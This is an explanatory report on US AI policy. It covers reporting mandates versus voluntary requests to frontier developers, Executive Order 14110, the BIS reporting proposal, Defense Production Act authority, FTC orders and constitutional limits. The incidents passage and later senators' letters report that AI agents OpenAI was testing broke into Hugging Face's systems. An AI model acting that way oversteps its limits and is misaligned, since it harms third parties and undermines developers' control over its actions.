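# Mandatory Reporting and Voluntary Information Requests in US AI Policy

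## What is the difference between requiring AI developers to report and asking them to?

Governments in the United States learn about the most powerful AI systems mostly from the companies that build them, either by requiring information or by asking for it. A reporting mandate is a legal duty to give a government specified information, with a penalty for refusing. In an information request, a government asks for information or access to a model, and the developer may lawfully refuse. Federal officials tried both in 2023. The White House first collected voluntary promises from leading developers, then set up the first federal reporting requirement by executive order. States and members of Congress have since added their own versions.

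How a government gets information is a separate question from what it may do with it, though people who argue about "mandatory reporting" often have both in mind. An official who reads a report about a dangerous model may have the power to stop the company from releasing the model, or may have no power to act on the report at all.

### What developers know and governments do not

The companies in question train frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Which models qualify changes over time, since a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary by 2026. Lawmakers need a more stable criterion, and they often choose training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while a model learns from data. A developer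 can estimate that number before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), more than any system at the time had used.

Before releasing a model, developers run safety tests. They check, for instance, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether users can get around its safeguards. They publish some of the results in a system card, or a model card if it covers the model without the software around it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on federal purchasing from the White House budget office, lists the usual contents: a summary of the training process, the risks identified and the steps taken against them, and scores on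 standard tests.

Unless a law says otherwise, the developer decides what goes into the card. Schuett and colleagues base their proposals for regulation on several assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The last two assumptions explain why officials want information from developers and why some do not want developers to choose what to share.

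Five kinds of information come up repeatedly. The first is training plans, which show what is coming and roughly when. The second is test results, which show what a model can do. Outsiders often need access to the model as well as written results, because a thorough test may require a version with its safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply. The third is security information, which mostly covers how a developer protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers have more reason to keep this information private than any other kind, because a detailed account of their defenses would help a thief.

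Incidents are the fourth kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The hack was already public knowledge when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible, according to the letter in Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Outsiders had to wait for OpenAI to tell them the cause.

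Internal use is the easiest to overlook. Developers run their strongest models in-house, sometimes for months before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that if developers report only when they release a model, uses not tied to a particular release, such as ongoing AI research, may go unreported. Among other questions, it suggests asking developers what proportion of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, which no outsider could work out from a finished product. The paper acknowledges that such disclosures carry security, commercial and public-relations risks for developers, and one option it suggests is to share the details privately with regulators or independent evaluators.

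### Three tests

A mandate differs from a request in where the duty comes from, what happens if the developer refuses, and what protects the information once the government has it.

A developer must report when a statute requires it, or when an agency requires it through a regulation or order issued under a statute. An agency may also need legal authority to request information, but the developer does not have to answer. Promises and contracts fall between requirements and requests, because the developer takes on the duty to report by signing.

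When a company refuses to provide information, the law can penalize it if reporting was required, but not if it was only requested. A company that turns down a request may still get bad press, lose a sale or annoy an official, and these consequences can hurt it more than a fine would. The request is still legally voluntary, though the company may not be very free to refuse in practice.

The rules for keeping submitted information confidential have a more complicated history. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, so a rival or a journalist could ask for a developer's reports. The act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information, but Congress never defined "confidential". The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* traces how courts have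 interpreted it. From 1974, the leading test protected information if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause the submitter substantial competitive harm. In 1992, a federal appeals court limited that test to information that the government had required. For the next 27 years, information that a company volunteered had better protection, because it counted as confidential as long as the company did not customarily make it public.

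The Supreme Court ended the split in 2019, in a case about how much individual stores received in food stamps. It saw no persuasive reason to give one word "two such radically different constructions". Commercial information now counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is strictly necessary, but the Department of Justice advises agencies to look for one. An agency can give the assurance expressly or imply it by how it has treated similar records. If the agency warns submitters that it will publish what they send, the information loses this protection.

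So the federal public-records test no longer separates mandates from requests, and what the agency promised matters more than whether it required the information or asked for it. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the wider protection could make some companies more willing to supply information, which may help officials who can only ask. States have their own public-records laws, and a legislature that creates a reporting duty can write an exemption into the same statute.

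### From a request to a mandate

Between an open invitation and a statute lie several arrangements. They run roughly from the easiest to refuse to the hardest.

Nobody is required to answer a public request for comment. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published two dozen questions about the security of AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites statutes that authorize the agency, CAISI's parent body, to do research and compile data, but those statutes don't require anyone to reply. The notice warned respondents to leave out confidential business information because NIST would post every comment without redaction. A request in this form can therefore collect opinions and good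 practice, but not confidential information.

A letter from a member of Congress is more specific, because it names a company and a deadline. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and requested a wide range of documents, with answers to the questions due by October 1. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own account of the incident. Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information for judging its models' risks. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to press questions by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Journalists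 wrote that the senators "demanded" information, but legally they only requested it, because a letter is not a legal order like the subpoenas a congressional committee can issue.

A developer that signs a commitment at least agrees to it in public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. That wording makes it hard to say what would count as breaking the promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a newer accord in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Internal progress reports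 under the accord go to a board-level committee at each company.

A testing agreement lets officials examine the model itself. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. This access is far more than any letter is likely to obtain, but no law required the developers to sign the agreements.

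A developer that refuses a contract condition can lose government business. Under the OMB memo, federal agencies that buy a large language model must request its acceptable use policy, its model, system or data card, user guides, and a channel for complaints about its output. The memo binds the agencies, so a developer that would rather not answer can decline to sell. Once the developer has signed, the agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure to comply. The memo aims to keep ideological bias out of government chatbots, so its terms do little to address concerns about catastrophic risk, and OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as weights where they can avoid it. The same mechanism would work for other subjects. It is weaker when agencies buy AI through resellers, as many do, because resellers know only what the original developer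 is willing to pass on.

A company must answer a compulsory order. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, resolved to use its compulsory powers on companies that offer AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or confidant. Each company that received an *Order to File a Special Report* had 45 days to answer questions about its advertising, safety and data handling. Federal law provides for daily fines if a company ignores such an order. The agency still has to choose the companies and write the questions, and a company's duty ends when it files the report.

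A statutory duty lasts until the legislature repeals it, and it covers every company that meets the statute's definition. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the statute exempts the incident reports from the state's public-records law. Legislators wrote in the law's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, that not all developers had been reporting consistently or sufficiently when reporting was voluntary.

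A government can use several of these at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends requiring developers to report harmful events and letting people who use the models report them voluntarily. The federal cybersecurity agency already accepts both mandatory and voluntary incident reports through the same website.

### What a government may do with the answer

Suppose a developer tells officials that its new model can find unknown flaws in banking software. Officials might only be able to stay informed, though this would still let them warn the banks. The law might instead treat the finding as a trigger, a reported fact that allows or requires the government to act on the model. Or, under a licensing system, the developer would have needed permission before release, and officials could withhold it.

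An agency can keep a report confidential and still use it against the company that filed it, unless a use restriction (a rule limiting what the government may do with the information) prevents this. Mandatory and voluntary reports can each come with or without a use restriction, though two of the examples below have to come from outside AI.

| | Officials stay informed | Officials act when a trigger is met | Officials withhold permission |
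|---|---|---|---|
| **Information request** | CAISI's testing agreements | Federal purchasing terms: the agency can cancel its own contract | No legal power, but a developer may wait for approval anyway |
| **Reporting mandate** | California's incident reports | Carmakers' defect reports: the federal road-safety regulator can order a recall | New medicines: no sale until the Food and Drug Administration approves |

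California's law requires developers to report incidents, and the state can penalize those that don't. But the law gives officials no power to act on the model, so a report does not let them take it off the market.

The opposite corner of the table is a request that comes with a threat. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. If developers start waiting for government approval that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing.

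Small changes in drafting can move a rule from one category to another. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying them. This is a reporting mandate with an early deadline. If the bill also required the department to approve the filing, it would become a licensing requirement.

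Whether a developer must report and whether officials can use its answer to block a product are separate legal questions, but a developer will consider both when deciding how candid to be. If officials can block a product based on the answer, the developer has a reason to refuse a voluntary request, and to report as little as the law allows when reporting is mandatory.

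## How did the first federal reporting mandate work, and why did it end?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to make private companies report on the most powerful AI models and on the computers that could train them. Leading developers had promised the White House that summer to work toward sharing some of the same information, but the order made reporting mandatory. The mandate only kept officials informed. It gave the government no power over a model, even if a company reported something alarming. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

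### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the Secretary 90 days to impose reporting requirements on two groups, but did not bind any company by itself. Companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or had shown an intent to, would have to keep the government informed about them. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and computing power.

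The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for roughly what people now call a frontier model. The definition covered large models with broad training data and many applications if they performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Models were covered even if they had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

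In practice, the duty depended on the amount of computing. Until the Secretary set other conditions, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. The duty also covered any cluster of machines in a single data center that were connected by links of more than 100 gigabits a second and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

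Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held each model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and the steps they had taken in response. NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy and spread itself.

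Section 4.2 required developers to report the tests they had run, but it did not require them to run any. A company that never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons therefore had nothing to report on the subject. The list of required reports also did not include incidents. However, the duty began with training rather than release, so it covered models that developers meant to keep in-house.

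Section 4.2 did not let officials stop a training run or a release, and companies did not have to wait for a reply before going ahead with either. If a red-team test had shown that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report the result, but section 4.2 would still have allowed it to release the model the same day. To prevent the release, officials would have had to persuade the company or use another law.

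The same section also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies. It required the Secretary to propose rules under which those companies would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Biden relied on emergency powers against cyber threats for this scheme, according to the message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. The developers' reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, and the dispute over that law did not affect the cloud scheme.

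### How much computing the thresholds meant

A cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10^20 operations a second. It would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

That figure holds only if every chip runs at full speed the whole time. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If the cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed, the job takes 11.6 ÷ 0.4, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold thus covered machines that could produce a reportable model in about a month. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format then common for training, so a cluster at the threshold would have needed around 100,000 chips.

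Each threshold covered cases that the other missed. A developer with a cluster half as fast could train the same model in 58 days and would have to report the model but not the cluster. A cloud company that used a huge cluster for thousands of small jobs would have to report the cluster even if no single model came near 10^26 operations. The biological threshold was far lower, at 10^23 operations, which the cluster in the example would pass in about 42 minutes at 40% use.

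### From a pilot survey to a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the Commerce Department's 90-day deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS, which administers export controls and studies defense-related industries, later called the survey a pilot.

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, but a survey records the situation on only one date. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a permanent system. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, any individual in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A foreign company training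 a model abroad on its own machines would not have had to report.

Under the proposal, a developer would email BIS by the 15th of April, July, October and January if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one in the next six months. Owners and builders of large clusters would do the same. The first email would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS asked the company to clarify an answer, the company would have seven days to respond, and BIS could extend that deadline.

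Suppose a developer decides in March to start a large training run in August. It must tell BIS by April 15, because that notice covers everything planned until October 15. If BIS sends its questions on May 1, the answers are due on May 31. Well before the run began, officials would know how the company protects its systems and how its earlier models did in testing.

Under this schedule, a developer that decided suddenly to train a model could finish before its first notice was due. If the developer in the example above decided on April 20 to start on May 1, its 29-day run would end around May 30, but the first notice would not be due until July 15. Such cases would probably have been rare, because few companies could arrange so large a run that quickly. But a cluster ten times as fast could finish the same run in about three days, and the proposal did not require developers to wait for the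 next reporting date before starting.

Once a company had reported, it could stop only after confirming for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing new to report.

BIS's proposal also widened the subjects that companies would have to report on. The order listed training, weights and red-team results. The proposal added a fourth, covering other information about safety and reliability and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This would have let officials ask about incidents and internal use. BIS attributed all four subjects to the order, but the published text of section 4.2(a)(i) lists only three. Under the proposal, BIS's questions "may not be limited to" these four subjects.

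The thresholds changed too, mainly for clusters.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of cluster | A single data center | No condition |
| Network speed | More than 100 gigabits a second | More than 300 gigabits a second |
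| Computing speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, not counting gains from sparsity |

Dropping the single-site condition widened the rule, because a company could no longer avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two buildings if a chain of fast links still connected the machines. The other two changes narrowed the rule. Fewer clusters have links of 300 gigabits a second. Chips can also run faster by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, a shortcut called "sparsity", and chipmakers often advertise that higher speed. BIS excluded it, which lowered a given machine's official speed.

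BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported. BIS seems to have worried more about theft of the information than about paperwork. In its notice, it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

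### The power to compel answers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Act now lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work. The President can also use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of goods needed for national defense. Section 705, one of the Act's general provisions, grants a power to collect information.

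Section 705 entitles the President to obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or other means, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. Officials can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The authority expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

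The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses the power for industrial base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires to companies about capacity relevant to national defense. Most cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The power attracted little attention before it was applied to AI. When BIS wrote general rules for its surveys in 2015, it received two comments and made no changes.

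Willfully refusing to comply is a crime. The text that PocketLaw reprints sets the penalty at a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The risk of an executive being prosecuted is a stronger reason to answer, though prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful.

The section also bars the government from publishing or disclosing submitted information if the company requests confidential treatment, unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defense. This is stronger protection than the general public-records exemption for business information, because a company can obtain it by asking. BIS went further in its AI proposal, saying it would treat all submissions as confidential.

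Section 705 does not restrict how officials use the information they collect, so they may act on it if another law gives them the power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has chosen to tell respondents to some of its compulsory surveys that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. Its AI proposal contained no such assurance. BIS said officials would use the answers to judge which models were secure enough for defense products and whether the government needed to support the development of particular kinds of model.

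Those uses could still hurt a developer's business. A poor security report might lose it a defense customer, for example, but would not keep the model off the commercial market.

### Whether a defense law could cover commercial AI

Critics complain that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes that have little to do with defense. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that rests on an ever-expanding idea of national defense. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a Hudson Institute report, acknowledges that some of its uses relate less directly to defense than others. Some members of Congress objected when Biden used the Act to support clean energy. The Trump administration has since used it for fossil fuels, including $42 million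 in October 2026 for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

These complaints are mostly about subsidies, and the AI mandate gave no company a subsidy. But the worry that almost any important industry can qualify as "defense" if a president says so still applies.

The objection to the AI mandate is that section 705 exists to help the government administer the Defense Production Act, using surveys to assess whether industry can supply what the military needs. Section 4.2 instead sought information on whether commercial products, sold mostly to ordinary customers, might be dangerous. On this view, that is a matter for a product safety law, and Congress had not passed one for AI. A duty to report every quarter, with no end date, also looks little like an industry study. The Bureau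 of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) helped the critics by describing the information as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The proposed rule set no such standards, and section 705 authorizes the government to collect information, not to set standards.

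In its proposal, BIS pointed out that the Act defines national defense to include homeland security and military production, and that Congress had linked the country's ability to defend itself to the international competitiveness of its industry. BIS said that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models. It argued that if the defense industry was going to depend on the most advanced models, the government needed to know who was building them and whether there would be enough of them.

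The bureau used the same argument to explain the questions about safety. An unreliable model inside a weapon could kill people, so the government needed test results. A model that an enemy could disable or manipulate was useless to the military, so the government needed to know how models were protected. The defense industry also had to prepare for adversaries who used these models, and officials could not decide what to invest in without knowing what the models could do.

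This is a good argument for asking about security and reliability. A missile maker's software supplier is part of the defense industry in any ordinary sense, even if most of its customers are civilians. The argument is weaker for biological weapons. If the government knew that a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen, it might buy more vaccines, which would be a kind of defense investment. But the more obvious reason to want that information is to keep amateurs from using the chatbot, which the Act does not provide for.

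On the wording alone, the government probably had the better case, because "any person" and "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" are both broad phrases. The Act already treated industrial strength as part of defense, so BIS did not need to invent the connection. The critics' stronger argument is that Congress should decide whether to create a permanent system for monitoring the risks of commercial AI, and what officials may do with the answers. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute before the mandate ended.

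### Revocation, and what remains

The mandate ended because it depended on a presidential order that the next president opposed. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked Biden's order along with many others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. Because Biden had relied on an existing law, he could create the reporting duty in three months and Trump could remove it, both without a vote in Congress.

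The proposed rule never took effect. It would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but the current list in the eCFR, the online edition of those regulations, ends at 702.6. Companies that had answered the 2024 survey no longer had to update their answers under the order. The statute's confidentiality clause still protected what they had already submitted, because the revocation did not change the statute.

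The survey power is also part of the statute, and it lasts as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress most recently let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. The law that ended the lapse extended the Act only to January 30, 2026, and a second law, in December 2025, extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending bill then moved the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the bill became law in early September.

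As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but will expire in six days unless Congress extends it again. A House bill would renew it until September 2031. The responsible committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The bill would limit when presidents can force companies to put government contracts first. It would also expand the Act's definition of national defense, which some people already consider too broad.

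It is unclear whether the survey power would survive if the Act lapsed. Section 705 allows the President to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which seems to extend the power until late 2028. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) omits section 705 from its list of sections that do not expire with the rest of the Act. A company that received a survey during a lapse could argue that the power had expired, and the government could cite the two-year provision in response.

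While the Act is in force, BIS could survey frontier developers again without a new law or executive order. Its authority comes from the order that delegated the Act's powers, which Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect. The Paperwork Reduction Act could be an obstacle, because under it nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. BIS had a general approval for industrial surveys, which it planned to use for AI reporting in 2024. A 2025 Department of Commerce notice about that approval still lists answers as mandatory under section 705. BIS has also continued to study industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about additive manufacturing (3D printing).

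A new AI survey could cover much of what the 2024 survey did, within the constitutional limits on compelled disclosure. But a single survey would not keep the information current. For that, BIS would have to send surveys repeatedly or propose another rule like the one it abandoned, and either would revive the dispute over whether the Act gives it that authority. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary requests to mandates. Its June 2026 order gives agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but leaves developers to decide whether to offer early access to their models.

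## What can the government lawfully compel developers to disclose?

Officials could also use existing laws other than the Defense Production Act to question AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions in writing, and has sent such orders to AI companies at least twice. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas.

The Constitution limits these powers and any reporting mandate that Congress or a state might enact, but it still permits many disclosure requirements. A government can usually require a developer to give an agency facts about its models in confidence. Its legal case is weaker if the developer must publish the information, and weakest if the developer must publish an opinion on a disputed subject.

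### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission require companies to report on their business, conduct, practices and management. The commissioners vote on each set of orders. They don't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law, because the section allows what the FTC calls "wide-ranging studies that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". If the agency suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, as it did to OpenAI in July 2023.

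In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Partnerships, Signaling Intensified Focus on Emerging Tech* (Lent, Martino and colleagues, 2024) described the inquiry as one of several signs that competition officials were watching the industry closely. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The agency asked for the agreements, the reasoning behind them, and information about their practical effects, including how they affected decisions about new products.

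FTC staff published their findings a year later, in January 2025. The cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and certain consultation and control rights, and the developers had promised to spend much of the invested money on their partners' cloud services. Staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers and give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that rivals lacked.

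The FTC voted 3–0 to send the September 2025 orders on companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve the characters that chatbots play, what they tell parents, and how they test for harm before and after release. Commissioner Holyoak had encouraged a study because companies' own employees might have warned them that they were doing too little to protect young users. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet.

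A company that objects to an order can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the order. Court enforcement is a more serious threat than the fine for a late report, which is only several hundred dollars a day. The FTC may publish what it learns, but the statute bars it from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. If a congressional committee asks for that information, the FTC can still provide it after notifying the company.

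The FTC could send similar questions to every leading frontier developer. The Paperwork Reduction Act's approval rule applies only when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, and the most important frontier developers might number fewer than ten. But the FTC's authority covers competition and consumer protection, so it could more easily defend a question about the accuracy of a company's safety claims than one about preparations for war.

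### Congressional subpoenas

A congressional committee can compel testimony and documents if its chamber's rules give it that power. Many House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees usually need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. If a Senate committee subpoenaed OpenAI for answers to the questions Senator Hawley sent it in September 2026, the company would be legally required to respond.

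The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, but the Supreme Court requires only that Congress be looking into a subject on which it could pass a law, and AI safety plainly qualifies. A company generally can't sue the committee to block a subpoena in advance, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. It can refuse to comply and raise its objections if Congress tries to punish it. The chamber may then refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution for contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. Most companies negotiate the scope of the request long before that.

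The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so journalists cannot use it to obtain material that a committee has received. But the committee can publish the material itself, because no statute restricts it the way the FTC's statute restricts the FTC. A congressional subpoena therefore puts a developer's confidential information at greater risk of disclosure than an FTC order does. A House subpoena also expires when that Congress ends, so it is better suited to investigating a single event than to collecting regular reports.

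### How much an agency may ask for

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies to government demands for a company's records. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order against price fixing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a test that favors agencies. The inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency can investigate just to check that nobody is breaking the law.

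Most of the reports that officials have wanted from AI developers would easily pass this test. A request for a named model's cybersecurity test results is specific and relevant to the work of any agency that Congress has put in charge of AI security. A request for every internal message that mentions safety would be easier to challenge. Officials who wanted to inspect a developer's premises would face stricter rules. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply.

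A developer also can't refuse to answer on the grounds that its answers would expose it to prosecution, because the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, not corporations.

### Trade secrets and public records

The government must pay for private property it takes for public use, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to use and disclose data the company had submitted to register its products.

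The Supreme Court based its answer on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute let companies designate trade secrets and guaranteed protection for them. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking. From 1978, the statute let the agency disclose health and safety data. A company that knew this and still submitted data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide had no similar claim. Even where Monsanto had a claim, it could seek compensation but not block the disclosure.

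The Monsanto case gives confidential AI reports a clear legal advantage over published ones. A description of how a developer protects its model weights keeps its commercial value if the agency keeps it confidential, but publication could destroy that value. A legislature can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by stating in the statute what officials may release, but that notice may not be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists that the state could publish. Monsanto had received permission to sell its products in return for its data. A reporting mandate without licensing gives developers nothing comparable, so the government would find it harder to argue that they had agreed to an exchange.

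The public can also obtain information through a records request. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the food-stamp case discussed earlier, made this less likely for compulsory reports by ending the rule that gave them weaker protection under Exemption 4. The exemption only permits an agency to withhold records, but a specific confidentiality clause, like the FTC's, can require it to. Developers can also sue to stop an agency from releasing their secrets.

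### When a report is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and laws that force companies to disclose information can infringe it. Judges review these laws under tests of varying strictness. Under strict scrutiny, a law usually fails because the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The lightest test requires little more than a reasonable relationship between the disclosure requirement and a legitimate goal.

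The most lenient test for compelled disclosures comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to say so. It reasoned that advertisers have only a small interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, so the state may require them to disclose it unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts would have good reason to apply the same test to a rule that developers publish a model's error rate.

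In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. It refused because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. Under *NIFLA*'s reasoning, a law requiring a developer to disclose facts about its own model would be more likely to survive than one requiring it to repeat the state's view that AI threatens humanity.

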